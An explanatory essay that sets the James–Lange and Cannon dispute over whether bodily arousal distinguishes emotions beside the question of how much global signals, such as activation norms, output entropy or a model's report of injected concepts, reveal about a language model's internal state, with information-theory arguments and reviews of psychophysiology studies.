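# Can a global arousal signal tell specific internal states apart? Bodily emotion research and the interpretation of neural networks

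## The James–Lange dispute and the question it raises for neural networks

According to the James–Lange theory, an emotion is a person's perception of changes in their own body. The American philosopher and psychologist William James, in *What is an Emotion?* (1884), and the Danish physician Carl Lange, in an 1885 monograph, arrived at this theory independently. The physiologist Walter Cannon attacked it in *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions* (1927), and one of his arguments is still disputed. If the heart, blood vessels and glands respond in much the same way to fear and to rage, then bodily arousal (how activated a person is, whatever the emotion) cannot show which emotion is present. People who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. They can summarise the state of a whole network in one coarse measurement, a global signal, but it is unclear how much this reveals about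 which state the network is in.

### The bear

James argued that bodily changes come before the feeling of emotion, reversing the common-sense order in which a person meets a bear, feels afraid, and runs because of the fear. On his account, the sight of the bear sets off the bodily changes directly, much like a reflex. The heart speeds up, breathing goes shallow, the limbs tremble, and the legs run. Sensory nerves carry signals about these changes back to the brain, and "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". Without these changes, James held, a person could still judge that running was wise but could not feel afraid.

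For his main argument, James asked readers to imagine a strong emotion and then remove, one by one, every feeling of its bodily symptoms. For rage, these would be the heat in the chest, the flushed face and the clenched teeth. He thought that only a cold judgement that somebody deserves punishment would remain. He admitted that some people he asked to try this disagreed. He also limited the claim to what he called the standard emotions, such as fear, anger, surprise and rapture, and excluded quieter pleasures like that of solving a problem.

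Lange attributed emotion entirely to the nerves that widen and narrow the blood vessels, whereas James also included the viscera (the internal organs), the skin and the muscles. Both versions seem to require that the bodily feedback that makes up fear differ from the feedback that makes up anger. *Feelings and the body* (Friedman, 2010) spells out this assumption in a history of the theory's influence. In its modern form, which psychologists call autonomic specificity, the assumption is that each emotion category has its own distinguishable pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system.

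The autonomic nervous system consists of the nerves that regulate the heart, vessels, glands, gut and other organs without deliberate control. Two of its branches matter most for emotion. The sympathetic branch leaves the middle part of the spinal cord and prepares the body for exertion by speeding the heart, narrowing many blood vessels, widening the pupils, slowing digestion and activating the sweat glands. It also makes the core of the adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood. The parasympathetic branch, which runs mostly through the vagus nerve from the brainstem, slows the heart and promotes digestion. Because both branches act on the heart, a faster pulse can come from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or a mixture, and the pulse alone does not show which. Sensory fibres carry signals from the organs back to the brain, and James's theory depends on them.

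### Cannon's five objections

Cannon had studied under James as an undergraduate at Harvard, and by the 1920s he had spent years researching the physiology of fear and rage. He raised five objections to the James–Lange theory.

1. Cutting the viscera off from the brain leaves emotional behaviour intact. Charles Sherrington severed the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs so that the brain lost its connections with the heart, lungs, stomach and other organs, and one of these dogs went on showing anger, joy, disgust and fear. Cannon and two colleagues removed the entire sympathetic division in cats. The cats still hissed, growled and bared their teeth at a barking dog, though their hair no longer stood on end.
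2. The same visceral changes occur in very different emotions, and in states that are not emotions at all.
3. The viscera are poorly supplied with sensory nerves. In the nerves that serve them, sensory fibres may be only a tenth as numerous as outgoing ones, and surgeons have cut and burned the gut of patients who were awake without causing any discomfort.
4. Visceral changes are too slow. Smooth muscle takes between a quarter of a second and almost a full second to begin responding in the animals Cannon lists, and the electrical response of human skin takes about three seconds. People often react emotionally to a picture within 0.8 seconds.
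5. Producing the visceral changes artificially, by injecting adrenaline, does not usually produce the emotion.

Cannon's objections to the theory are not equally strong. The animal experiments show that emotional *behaviour* survives without feedback from the internal organs, but Cannon conceded that nobody could say whether the animals still felt anything. He still counted the experiments against the theory, because James and Lange had predicted that feeling would largely or wholly vanish, and the animals displayed emotion with no loss of intensity. He proposed instead that the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, sends signals to the body and the cortex at nearly the same time, so the feeling can begin before feedback from the organs arrives.

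Cannon's second objection is the one that applies to other kinds of system. He listed the effects of sympathetic activity: the heart speeds up, small arteries contract, the airways widen, blood sugar rises, the digestive glands and gut slow down, the skin sweats, the adrenal glands discharge, the pupils widen and the hairs stand up. He found these changes in both fear and rage. Fever and exposure to cold also produce most of them, including a faster heart, narrowed vessels, raised blood sugar, adrenal discharge and erect hairs. Early suffocation produces all of them, except perhaps sweating. Too much insulin, which lowers blood sugar, produces pallor, a rapid heart, wide pupils and heavy sweating. Cannon attributed the similarity to the wiring of the sympathetic system, which he believed discharges as a unit.

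He concludes from this that visceral responses are "too uniform" to distinguish emotions that feel very different. He also argues that if emotion were only the feeling of these changes, a chill, a fever or low blood sugar should feel like fear, which they do not.

Cannon's evidence is coarser than his conclusion. His comparison records whether the heart speeds up in a given state, but not by how much, how quickly, or in what proportion to the change in the blood vessels. Two states can show all the same signs and still differ on every one of those measures. Even the signs are not fully shared, since sweating occurs in some conditions and not others, which Cannon described as a minor variation. He had good grounds for saying that a short list of sympathetic signs does not separate fear from rage or from fever. But such a list cannot settle whether finer measurements would separate them, and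 psychologists went on to spend decades taking those measurements. Friedman thinks the overall trend of that work favours autonomic specificity for basic emotions, though he also calls the idea controversial.

The psychologist James Angell, defending James, granted in 1916 that several emotions might share one mass of visceral excitement, and suggested that they differ in the tone of the skeletal muscles. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued along similar lines. Cannon replied that Lange had given the muscles no part in emotion and James only a minor one. This is somewhat unfair to James, who in 1884 had called the part played by the voluntary muscles "equally prominent" with that of heartbeat and breathing. Cannon also cited the neurologist Henry Head, whose patients with damage to the thalamus felt exaggerated pleasure or distress in response to many stimuli, but not in response to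 the position of their limbs. Explaining the difference by muscle tone still means accepting that visceral excitement alone does not distinguish these emotions. It saves the theory by adding a second, more detailed channel to the coarse visceral one.

Critics in the 1880s and 1890s, before Cannon, had already objected that James's theory failed to tell one emotion from another, as Dixon (2012) recounts in *Emotion*. Cannon added physiology to the objection. Reisenzein and Stephan (2014), in *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, still judge the theory's central claim, that emotions are bodily feelings, very likely false. But a person can reject James's account of what an emotion is and still think that bodily signals carry information about which emotion is present, and only this weaker claim matters for the comparison with neural networks.

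### One state per emotion, or one per occasion

Many modern researchers take James to have meant that fear has one bodily pattern and anger another. In her 2017 book *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that James meant the opposite. On her reading, he tied a distinct bodily state to each *instance* of emotion, such as one person's fear on one night, and did not tie any single state to the category of fear. The philosopher John Dewey later named it the James–Lange theory and, in restating it, assigned a bodily state to each category.

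James's own text gives good support for the first half of this. He wrote in 1884 that the organs can change in so many combinations that every shade of emotion, a much finer division than a category, might have "a bodily reverberation as unique, when taken in its totality" as the mood itself. Gendron and Barrett (2009), in *Reconstructing the Past*, add a passage from 1894 in which James denied that there is any definite affection of anger in an "entitative" sense. They point out that Lange, not James, believed in an objective physiological signature for each kind of emotion. After the two names were joined, readers attributed Lange's view to James.

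Other passages suggest that James did think emotions have distinct bodily patterns. He confined his theory to emotions with "a distinct bodily expression", which Friedman takes as a commitment to such patterns. Six years later, in *The Principles of Psychology*, James wrote that objects of rage, love and fear affect breathing and circulation "in specific ways". Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, attribute part of the confusion to James himself, because he used the same phrase for a category of emotion and for an instance of it.

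Dewey's role is less clear. His 1894 paper *The Theory of Emotion. (I) Emotional Attitudes* does open by taking "the James-Lange theory" as given and proposing to connect it with Darwin's account of emotional expression. But Gendron and Barrett, writing eight years before Barrett's book, describe a different change. They say Dewey separated the state of being angry from the feeling of being angry, where James may have recognised only the feeling. James probably stressed variation more than his reputation suggests, and the step from instance to category was probably the work of several people.

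The correction matters because the two versions make different predictions. If each category has its own pattern, averaging many episodes of fear and many episodes of anger should give two different results. If only instances have patterns, the averages might coincide even though every episode was distinctive, and failure to find a signature for fear would not count against James. Cannon's second objection, that the same visceral state can occur with different feelings, also applies to the instance version, but it is easier to avoid there because James could always appeal to some part of the body that Cannon had left off his list.

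### What there is to measure in a network

The language models behind current chatbots are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that often has thousands of entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the *residual stream*. The numbers the network computes at a given layer while processing an input are its *activations*. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

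An activation vector, like an arrow, has a length and a direction. The length is its *norm*. For a vector $x$ with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$,

$$\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2}.$$

A vector's norm doesn't depend on its direction. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have norm 5. Most of what researchers have learned to read from activations depends on direction. They often find that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space of possible activations, so that the further the activation vector $x$ extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. To measure this, they take a vector $v$ of length 1 in that direction and compute the projection $x \cdot v$, which equals $\|x\| \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $v$.

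A *probe* is a simple classifier or projection that reads a state from activations in this way. Researchers usually fit a probe to separate activations from examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

*Concept injection*, also called steering, tests what a direction does by changing the model's activations along it. The researcher first finds a vector for a concept, often by averaging activations over texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes the effect on the output. This is somewhat like injecting adrenaline, except that the researcher chooses the content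 of the injection as well as the dose.

With this vocabulary in place, four measurements look like candidates for the role that arousal plays in Cannon's argument.

- **Overall activation size.** This is the norm of the residual stream at some layer, perhaps averaged over tokens. It is the most literal counterpart of "how much is going on", and it discards direction completely.
- **Output uncertainty.** A common measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. A model split evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon" has an entropy of one bit. So does a model split evenly between "yes" and "no".
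- **An arousal axis.** This is a direction that orders emotion concepts from low to high intensity, with calm near one end and terror and rage near the other. It is not the norm. A vector can be long and have almost no extent along this axis.
- **A report that something is unusual.** After a concept injection, a researcher can ask the model whether anything about its internal state seems odd. An answer of "yes" is *detection*. Naming the injected concept is *identification*, and a model might manage one without the other.

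These signals are global in different senses. The norm and the entropy each reduce everything to a single number by definition. The arousal axis is one coordinate among thousands, and is coarse only because many different emotions share a position on it. A report is text and can be as detailed as one likes, but it becomes a coarse signal when it indicates only that something is wrong.

Published comparisons between emotion research and network internals come mainly from studies that look for emotion concepts inside language models. These studies borrow two axes from psychology, arousal and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), and check whether the model arranges its emotion concepts along similar lines. James, Cannon and their contemporaries wrote about people and animals, so treating the norm, the entropy or a bare report of oddness as a counterpart of autonomic arousal is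 an inference from analogy, with an obvious weakness. The viscera are separate organs that receive signals from the brain through nerves, so measuring them cannot recover any detail the brain did not send. A network's norm, however, is a property of the same vector that holds the detail. A researcher who reads only the norm has chosen to discard the vector's direction, maybe because the norm takes little computation and needs no labelled examples.

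### Who is reading the signal

Cannon's argument conflates two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether an outside observer, such as a physiologist with a pulse trace and a blood sample, could tell fear from rage. The second is whether the person who has the emotion could tell which one it was from the feedback of their own organs. James's theory requires that the person can, but most of the experiments that followed Cannon's paper address the first question.

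If visceral responses are the same across emotions, as Cannon argued, neither the person feeling an emotion nor a physiologist measuring their body could use those responses to identify it. His objections that the viscera have few sensory nerves and respond slowly apply only to the person, because a physiologist can measure a hormone that nobody feels and can wait three seconds for the skin to respond. But the person has seen the bear, and can combine a vague sense of agitation with knowledge of what caused it, which an observer with only the pulse trace cannot do.

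In a network, the outside observer and the system itself can differ more sharply in what they can measure. An observer with access to the activations can compute the norm exactly. The network's own layers mostly cannot read it directly, because in most current language models each layer first rescales the residual stream to a standard size and works on the rescaled copy. The norm still has effects, since adding the same vector turns a long vector less than a short one. Entropy is also hard for the network to read, because it describes the probabilities at the end of the computation, and the model ordinarily gets back only the token drawn from them as input for its next step. If a model can tell that it is uncertain, it has to do so from something earlier in its own processing.

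In principle, an observer can project a model's activations onto the arousal axis, and the model's later layers can read the same direction. When a model reports something unusual, it must first detect its own state, and the observer then reads the report. If the report is vague, the observer cannot tell from the words alone whether the internal state was indistinct or whether it was specific and the model had access to only a coarse trace of it.

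## Theory: how much one number can reveal about which state a system is in

Cannon believed that the sympathetic system discharges as a unit, and he used this to explain why fear and rage produce the same bodily changes. These two claims are easy to confuse because people use the word "global" for at least three different properties. A signal is *coarse* if one number or a handful of numbers describes it completely, *system-wide* if it is present in every part of the system, and *nonspecific* if different causes produce the same signal.

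A signal can have any one of these properties without the other two. A car's fuel gauge is coarse, but it measures a single tank, and its reading depends essentially on the amount of fuel. Blood reaches every organ, so its composition is system-wide, yet a laboratory can measure hundreds of substances in it, and some of them indicate a single disease. A sharp photograph of an identical twin's face is detailed and covers only a small part of the body, but a stranger still can't tell from it which twin it shows.

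If the sympathetic system discharged as a unit, its response would be coarse and system-wide, but it could still be specific if different emotions drove it to different levels. If fear always drove it to 80% of its maximum and rage to 40%, one reading would be enough to tell them apart. Whether a signal is nonspecific also depends on which alternatives it has to distinguish. A photograph of an identical twin is useless for telling which twin it shows, but very good for ruling out everyone else.

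The psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary sorted the possible relations between mental states and bodily measurements into one-to-one, one-to-many, many-to-one, many-to-many and none. Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues (2026) build on this scheme in *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony*. Heart rate is a standard many-to-one case, since threat, joy, mental effort and the regulation of body temperature can all raise it. *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* gives relaxation and attention as two states that slow it. Danyluck and colleagues say that one-to-one relations holding across all contexts have not been clearly established and are unlikely to be common. They treat specificity as a matter of degree, defined by how far an observation narrows the range of plausible states, which information theory gives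 a way to measure.

### Counting in bits

Let $S$ be the state of a system and $R$ a reading taken from it. Before the reading, an observer's uncertainty about the state is the entropy $H(S)$, taken over the possible states instead of over next tokens. After the reading some uncertainty usually remains. Its average over all possible readings is $H(S \mid R)$, and the *mutual information* is the difference:

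$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R).$$

Suppose fear and anger are the only possible states and are equally likely. A reading that always identifies the state carries one bit of information about it, and a reading with the same distribution in both states carries zero. With $M$ equally likely states, perfect identification takes $\log_2 M$ bits. The amount also depends on how common each state is. If a person is calm 99% of the time and afraid 1% of the time, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so no signal can reveal more than that about the person's state.

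The amount of information a signal carries, in bits, does not show which states it separates. *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation*, a paper on cell signalling, warns that one bit does not guarantee that two given signal strengths can be told apart without error. Suppose fear, anger, sadness and calm are equally likely. A signal that perfectly separated the aroused pair (fear and anger) from the quiet pair (sadness and calm) would carry one bit but would not separate fear from anger at all. A signal that identified the correct state about 81% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, would also carry about one bit. This is why *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses* reports the probability of correct discrimination for each pair of conditions alongside the total.

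### Why a summary cannot add information

Suppose that the state $S$ affects a set of measurements $X$, and that somebody computes a summary $T$ from $X$ alone. The *data processing inequality* states that

$$I(S;T) \le I(S;X).$$

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof for two categories, and it works for any number. The information that $X$ and $T$ jointly carry about the state splits up in two ways:

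$$I(S;X) + I(S;T \mid X) = I(S;T) + I(S;X \mid T).$$

Since $T$ depends only on $X$ (and perhaps some unrelated randomness), it adds no information about $S$ once $X$ is known, so $I(S;T \mid X)$ is zero. The term $I(S;X \mid T)$ is the information about the state that the measurements add once the summary is known, and it can't be negative. When this term is zero, the summary has lost no information about the state, and statisticians call the summary a *sufficient statistic* for the state.

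So an average of heart rate, sweating and breathing cannot reveal more about an emotion than the three measurements together, and the norm of an activation vector cannot reveal more than the vector. But the inequality doesn't determine how much information a summary loses. It also limits the summary only relative to all the measurements together, so an average can reveal more than any one of them. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, notes that processing can still reduce the impact of noise and make a computation tractable.

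### Noise sets the limit

A number with unlimited precision can hold any amount of information. For example, someone could combine ten measurements into one number by interleaving their digits, and a reader who knew the scheme could recover all ten. *Multiplexing information flow through dynamic signalling systems* makes the same point about cells, where a one-number channel can have arbitrarily large capacity if noise is ignored. In practice, the overlap between the values that different states produce limits what a reading can reveal.

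For a given input, a neural network's activations usually involve no meaningful noise. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that when a network maps inputs to activations deterministically through certain smooth functions, the mutual information between them is either infinite or a constant that doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A useful figure therefore requires specifying some noise. In a language model, the natural source is the variation among texts that count as instances of the same state, which can make the values for different states overlap. If an activation norm recorded to seven decimal places were unique to each of a thousand prompts, a lookup table could identify all of those prompts perfectly but would be useless for a new one.

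In people, part of the overlap comes from differences between individuals. A pulse of 85 might be a large rise for one person and a normal resting rate for another, so Danyluck and colleagues put more weight on change from a person's own baseline than on absolute levels. Subtracting the baseline can make the same instrument more informative.

Biologists have measured how much information a single noisy number carries in some systems. In a young fruit fly embryo, the activity of certain genes varies along the body, so it indicates a cell's position. *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* (Nikolić, Antonetti and colleagues, 2023) reports that the level of one such gene gives roughly two bits about position, twice what an on/off switch could give. Four genes together give about 4.2 bits, less than four times as much as one, because the information they provide partly overlaps.

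### Ten channels

An invented example shows how a summary can reveal that an emotion is present but not which one. Ten channels, which could be ten organs or ten coordinates of an activation vector, each have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Relative to calm, fear raises channels 1 to 5 by 0.75 and channels 6 to 10 by 0.25, while anger raises channels 1 to 5 by 0.25 and channels 6 to 10 by 0.75. An observer sees one set of readings, knows that it comes from one of two equally likely states, and picks the likelier one given the readings.

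Fear and anger both raise the plain average by 0.5. Averaging ten independent channels shrinks the noise's standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so fear and calm lie about 1.58 standard deviations apart. With the cut-off halfway between them, the reader is wrong only when noise pushes the average more than 0.79 standard deviations toward the other state, so it is right about 78.5% of the time. The average has the same distribution for fear and anger, so the reader can only guess between them.

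Subtracting the sum of channels 6 to 10 from the sum of channels 1 to 5 gives an expected result of +2.5 in fear and −2.5 in anger, with noise of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The separation is again 1.58 standard deviations, so this weighted pattern distinguishes fear from anger with about 78.5% accuracy.

| What the reader uses | Fear or calm | Fear or anger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten | 78.5% | 50% |
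| Channels 1–5 minus channels 6–10 | 65% | 78.5% |
| One channel from 1–5 | 65% | 60% |
| One channel from 6–10 | 55% | 60% |
| All ten, with the best weights for the task | 81% | 78.5% |

The average detects fear better than any single channel, but it is worse than even the weakest channel at telling fear from anger. Adding more channels would not help with telling fear from anger. With a hundred channels in the same proportions, the average would separate fear from calm 99.4% of the time, but fear from anger only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

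The weighted pattern, like the average, is a single number. It is a sufficient statistic for choosing between fear and anger, so the ten channels add no further information about that choice. The average's weights are therefore a bigger problem than its having only one dimension. A probe on a neural network is a weighted pattern of this kind. But using one requires knowing the weights, and a single pattern won't work for every distinction. The pattern that best separates fear from anger is worse than the average at detecting fear.

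Guessing fear or calm with 78.5% accuracy provides only about 0.25 bits of information if errors are equally common in both directions, leaving 0.75 bits of uncertainty about a one-bit question. At 60% accuracy, the guess provides about 0.03 bits. The average itself carries more, about 0.35 bits, because a value far from the cut-off justifies more confidence than a value near it. Rounding the average to one of two labels loses about 0.1 bits, an example of the data processing inequality.

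These results assume independent noise, which is probably false of bodies. A warm room or a flight of stairs affects many organs at once. Adding a shared disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5 to all ten channels lowers the average's accuracy for fear versus calm from 78.5% to 66%. The weighted pattern's accuracy for fear versus anger doesn't change, because the subtraction cancels the shared disturbance.

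### What a particular reader can use

Mutual information includes everything a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody can decipher them. It proposes counting only the information that a specified family of predictors can extract. By that measure, computation can increase information, since deciphering a message makes it usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

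A norm could be more useful than a linear probe if activations in two states scatter evenly in all directions around zero, but further out in one state than in the other. A linear probe would barely distinguish the states because the two clouds have the same centre, while a cut-off on the norm would separate them. The whole vector still contains at least as much information as its norm, but a linear probe can't extract it.

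The system that reads a signal can also add noise. Tikhonov, Little and Gregor (2015), in *Only accessible information is useful*, study embryo cells that respond to a chemical gradient and make errors each time they read its concentration. The paper shows that an extra stage of amplification can reduce the information in the signal while increasing the part that reaches the next stage. This happens when the cells also average over several readings and the amplification is strong enough to outweigh the errors of the extra stage.

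Cannon's objection that the viscera have few sensory nerves is of this kind. In the ten-channel example, a person whose nerves added noise of one standard deviation to the average would detect fear only 59% of the time, while a physiologist who read the same average exactly would detect it 78.5% of the time. If the body amplified the average fourfold before the nerves carried it, the person's accuracy would rise to 73%. Amplification would not help the person tell fear from anger, because the average is the same for both. In a transformer, the rescaling at each layer can further increase the observer's advantage.

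### Pattern, context and time

There are three ways round the limit on a nonspecific number, and they predict different experimental results.

If fear and anger differ in how activity is distributed across channels, a classifier that can weight the channels should tell them apart better than one given only the channels' average. Subtracting that average from every channel should also have little effect on accuracy for fear versus anger. In the example, that accuracy stays at 78.5% after the subtraction, while accuracy for fear versus calm falls to 65%.

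Danyluck and colleagues use the *biopsychosocial model*, a theory of how people respond to demanding tasks, as a real example. The model predicts that when people feel able to handle the task, the heart pumps more blood and resistance in the blood vessels falls. When they feel overwhelmed, it predicts that resistance rises and the heart's output falls or stays level. Heart rate alone would not distinguish the two states. The theory applies only to people who are actively engaged in the task, which researchers check by measuring how forcefully the heart contracts.

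The weights must also work on new cases. Barrett reads James as saying that each episode of fear may have its own bodily pattern. If so, a classifier could do well on the episodes used to set its weights and fail on later episodes or on other people. Good accuracy on people whose data were not used to set the weights would be evidence against the strongest version of that view, at least for the emotions and situations tested.

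**Add context.** Somebody who has seen the bear can take a racing pulse as fear. This does not break the data processing inequality, since the bear is a second source of information that does not pass through the pulse. If $C$ is the context and $T$ the bodily signal, then

$$I(S;T,C) = I(S;C) + I(S;T \mid C).$$

The first term is the information that context alone provides about the state, and the second is what the signal adds once the context is known. If the state is identified from context, the same reading should get different labels in different situations, and a misleading situation should change the label while the body stays the same. An experiment has to compare context plus signal with context alone, or researchers will credit the signal with information that the context already provided.

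Even when the context is known, a person could often be in more than one state. Danyluck and colleagues describe two strangers in the same friendly conversation who show the same sympathetic activation, one from excitement and the other from social anxiety. An observer who knew about the conversation still could not tell which was which.

**Following the signal over time can help tell states apart.** Suppose fear raises the average by 0.75 in the first minute and 0.25 in the second, and anger does the reverse. The mean over both minutes is the same for the two emotions, so it can't distinguish them. A reader who keeps the two values separate is right 87% of the time, if the noise is independent between minutes. Tikhonov and colleagues warn that people misapply the data processing inequality to signals like this, because a reader who watches a signal over time can learn more than it contains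 at any one moment.

Tang, Adelaja and colleagues (2021) tested this on immune cells in *Quantifying information accumulation encoded in the dynamics of biochemical signaling*. They exposed mouse macrophages to 13 conditions (five kinds of immune threat at various doses) and tracked the activity of a single protein, NFκB, in each cell for 12 hours. Identifying the condition perfectly would have taken about 3.7 bits. Their estimate of the available information rose over the course of the recording but stayed between one and two bits, the range given by all the methods they compared. When they shuffled the order of the time points, the estimate fell to about one bit, and they attribute this remaining information to the size of the response.

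Some pairs of threats became distinguishable within the first hour, and others only late in the recording. In cells with an impaired feedback loop, the protein's activity no longer oscillated, and the cells gained less information during the second hour. This is good evidence that the timing of the protein's activity carried some of the information, at least in these cells.

*Takens' theorem*, as *NIPS* (a paper on reconstructing networks from partial measurements) summarises it, shows that one number tracked over time can be enough to reconstruct a deterministic system's dynamics. If the system's state has $n$ dimensions, almost any single measurement taken at $2n+1$ or more successive moments is enough, up to a smooth change of coordinates. The guarantee requires that nothing outside influences the system, and exact reconstruction needs noiseless measurements. Neither condition holds for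 a person reacting to a threat, although *Arousal as a universal embedding for spatiotemporal brain dynamics* (2025) reports that pupil diameter followed over time can model much of the slow activity across a mouse's cortex.

The full time course of a signal should distinguish emotions better than its mean or peak does, and scrambling the order of its values should remove most of that advantage. The same test would work on a language model's activation norm or output entropy, recorded token by token.

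## Bodily measurements during induced emotions

Cannon compared fear and rage by listing which bodily signs appeared in each. From the 1950s onward, psychologists measured how large the bodily changes were. In the standard experiment, a volunteer sits quietly while sensors record a baseline. The researcher then tries to produce an emotion while the sensors keep recording, subtracts the baseline, and compares the changes across emotions.

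*Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (Kreibig, 2010) found that researchers most often use film clips to induce emotions. Others ask people to recall an event from their own lives, look at pictures, imagine a scripted scene or listen to music. To induce anger, researchers often harass the volunteer.

Heart rate is by far the most common measurement. Blood pressure gives two numbers, the peak during each heartbeat (systolic) and the lowest point between beats (diastolic). Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so researchers record either the general level of skin conductance or its brief rises, called skin conductance responses. Many also record breathing rate and finger temperature, which falls when blood vessels in the hand narrow. A few estimate total peripheral resistance, the combined resistance of the body's blood vessels to blood flow.

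No instrument can confirm that the intended emotion occurred, so researchers rely on what volunteers say they felt, or on the label the researchers themselves gave the film. Most also average each measurement over 30 or 60 seconds, which discards most of the information in the timing of the response.

### A short circuit and a set of posed faces

In 1953 Albert Ax tested fear and anger, Cannon's pair of emotions, on 43 people. He frightened them by staging a dangerous-looking short circuit in the recording equipment and angered them by having a technician treat them rudely. He computed 14 scores, such as the largest rise above the resting level, from seven kinds of recording. Seven of the scores differed between fear and anger. In anger, diastolic pressure rose more, heart rate fell further, skin conductance rose more often and muscle tension increased more. In fear, breathing sped up more,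 skin conductance rose further and muscle tension peaked more often.

At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect chance to produce fewer than one such difference in 14 comparisons, so the two responses differed. But Ax induced each emotion in only one way, so the differences might be specific to fear of electrocution and anger at a technician rather than typical of fear and anger in general.

*Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions* (Ekman, Levenson and Friesen, 1983) extended the comparison to six emotions. Only 16 people took part, 12 of them professional actors and four scientists who studied the face. In one task, they tensed named facial muscles until their faces formed an emotional expression. In the other, they relived an emotional experience. Heart rate rose more in anger, fear and sadness than in happiness, surprise and disgust, and finger temperature changed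 most in anger.

Together, these two measurements would sort the six emotions into three groups: anger alone, fear with sadness, and the remaining three. If they did this without error and the emotions were equally common, they would provide about 1.5 of the 2.6 bits needed to identify the emotion. This is an upper limit, because the reported differences are between averages and individual readings overlap. Heart rate alone provides much less. According to Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, heart rate rose by similar amounts in anger, fear and sadness in the same team's 1990 follow-up.

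In his summary of this work, *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions* (1992), Robert Levenson argued for "a limited set" of differences, well short of a complete signature for every emotion. He cited agreement from other laboratories for five of these differences.

Finger temperature is an unreliable marker of anger. Kreibig found three studies in which posing an angry face warmed people's fingers and one in which it cooled them. Studies that used other methods tended to report cooler fingers. Barrett raises a different objection in *Ekman, Levenson, and Friesen (1983)*, a note on the website for *How Emotions Are Made*. She argues that blood vessels widen and warm the hands whenever people face a demanding situation they feel able to cope with. If so, warm hands indicate this kind of situation, which occurs in some cases of anger but also in other states.

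### Counting directions across 134 publications

In 2000 John Cacioppo and colleagues pooled the results of 22 studies. They found some reliable differences between particular emotions, but some effects depended on how the researchers had induced the emotion. Negative and positive emotions differed more consistently than individual emotions did, and negative emotions produced stronger responses. Kreibig treats this as an intermediate position between specificity and uniformity. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, read the same analysis as showing relatively little specificity. Kreibig also notes that the analysis covered five negative emotions but only one positive one, left out breathing, and examined each measurement separately.

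Her own review covers 134 publications and 16 groups of emotions. For each emotion and measurement, she recorded whether each study found a rise, a fall or no change. She took the majority direction as typical if at least three studies agreed on it. This method lets her include studies with very different designs, but it gives a study of ten people as much weight as a study of a hundred, and a slight rise as much weight as a large one.

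By this count, fear and anger look alike in most respects. In both, the heart speeds up, systolic pressure rises, breathing quickens and the skin sweats. The main difference is that total peripheral resistance typically rises in anger and falls in fear. Fear was the only emotion in Kreibig's review with a typical fall, but the evidence is thin, since four studies of fear reported a fall and two reported a rise.

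Kreibig found much more specificity after she divided some emotions into subtypes. Disgust at contamination, such as dirty toilets or foul smells, usually raises heart rate or leaves it unchanged, while disgust at injuries and mutilation usually lowers it. Sadness divides in a similar way. When people watched a sad film, heart rate and electrical activity in the skin rose in those who cried and fell in those who did not. Films about an approaching loss, such as a man talking to his dying sister, also tended to raise bodily activity, while films about a loss that had already happened, such as the death of Bambi's mother, tended to lower it.

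These divisions may be real, but Kreibig drew them after seeing the results. Almost any mixed set of findings can be divided into groups with consistent results, so a fair test would be to predict the response to new films from the subtype alone. One division follows the method used to induce the emotion. Looking at erotic or appetising material usually slows the heart, while imagining it speeds the heart up. The emotion label is the same in both cases, and the change in method could entirely explain the difference in heart rate.

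Crying changes breathing and muscle activity, so the faster heart rate may reflect the crying itself more than a separate kind of sadness. Siegel and colleagues ask whether such subtypes are new emotion categories or the same emotion in different circumstances. Either way, "sadness" does not predict whether the heart will speed up or slow down.

### Fingerprints and populations

Siegel and co-authors, including Barrett and the psychophysiologist Karen Quigley, name the two sides of the dispute. According to the *fingerprint hypothesis*, episodes of anger share a bodily pattern that episodes of other emotions lack. The pattern may vary a little, as a real fingerprint does with pressure and sweat, but it remains recognisable. On this view, larger variations come from something outside the emotion, such as an effort to hide it or a measurement error.

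According to the *population hypothesis*, anger is a collection of varied episodes that people group together for some purpose. The body does whatever each situation requires, so someone who shouts in anger should have a different bodily response from someone who freezes. The hypothesis is close to Barrett's reading of James.

The population hypothesis is harder to refute. It predicts large variation within each emotion, but the averages may be the same for every emotion or distinctive for each, and no single episode has to match its emotion's average. A distinctive average for anger would therefore support the fingerprint hypothesis without being evidence against the population hypothesis. The better test is to measure how much episodes of the same emotion differ.

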